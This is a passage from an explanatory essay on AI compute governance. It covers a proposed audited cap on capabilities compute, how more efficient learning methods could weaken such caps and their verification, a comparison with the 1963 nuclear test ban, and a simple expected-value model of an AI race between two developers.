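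Limits on how companies use compute depend most on the learning method. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies log every job on their chips, identify which ones advance AI capabilities, and publish the totals after an independent audit. Companies would then move compute from capabilities research to other uses, such as serving customers. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (AI rapidly improving AI) by a year.

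Their example company spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research, so a 15% cap would reduce this by a factor of about 4.3. If a causal method then made each unit of compute ten times as productive, that 15% could support as much research as 150% of the company's compute would have before. The company could then do more than twice as much capabilities research as it did before the cap, while disclosing its compute use accurately and complying with the agreement. The audit would still be useful, but the cap would have to be much tighter.

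Agreements between rival countries are even harder, because each side may refuse to admit the other's inspectors. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* compares the problem to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The treaty allowed underground tests, which nobody could detect from a distance. Similarly, a data centre that is training its own successor looks from outside like one that is answering users' questions. A causal system that needed only 100 chips would not even require a large data centre. If such systems worked, the restrictions on chip exports to China that Amodei supports would also do less to preserve the US lead.

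The New Indian Express piece also describes a mathematical model of a race between two developers. In one situation, the leader pauses while the other developer races to catch up. According to the piece, this ends when the second developer expects a greater loss from a catastrophe, not when its supply of chips falls.

A simpler calculation shows how causal systems could push in either direction. Suppose the second developer races whenever

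p × V > q × C

where p is its chance of winning, V the value of winning, q the chance that racing causes a catastrophe, and C the cost of one. If p is 0.2, V is 100, q is 0.01 and C is 1,000, racing has an expected benefit of 20 and an expected cost of 10, so the developer races. If a causal model that both sides trusted showed that q was really 0.05, the expected cost would rise to 50 and the developer would stop. But if a cheap causal method also raised its chance of winning to 0.6, the expected benefit would be 60, and it would race again.
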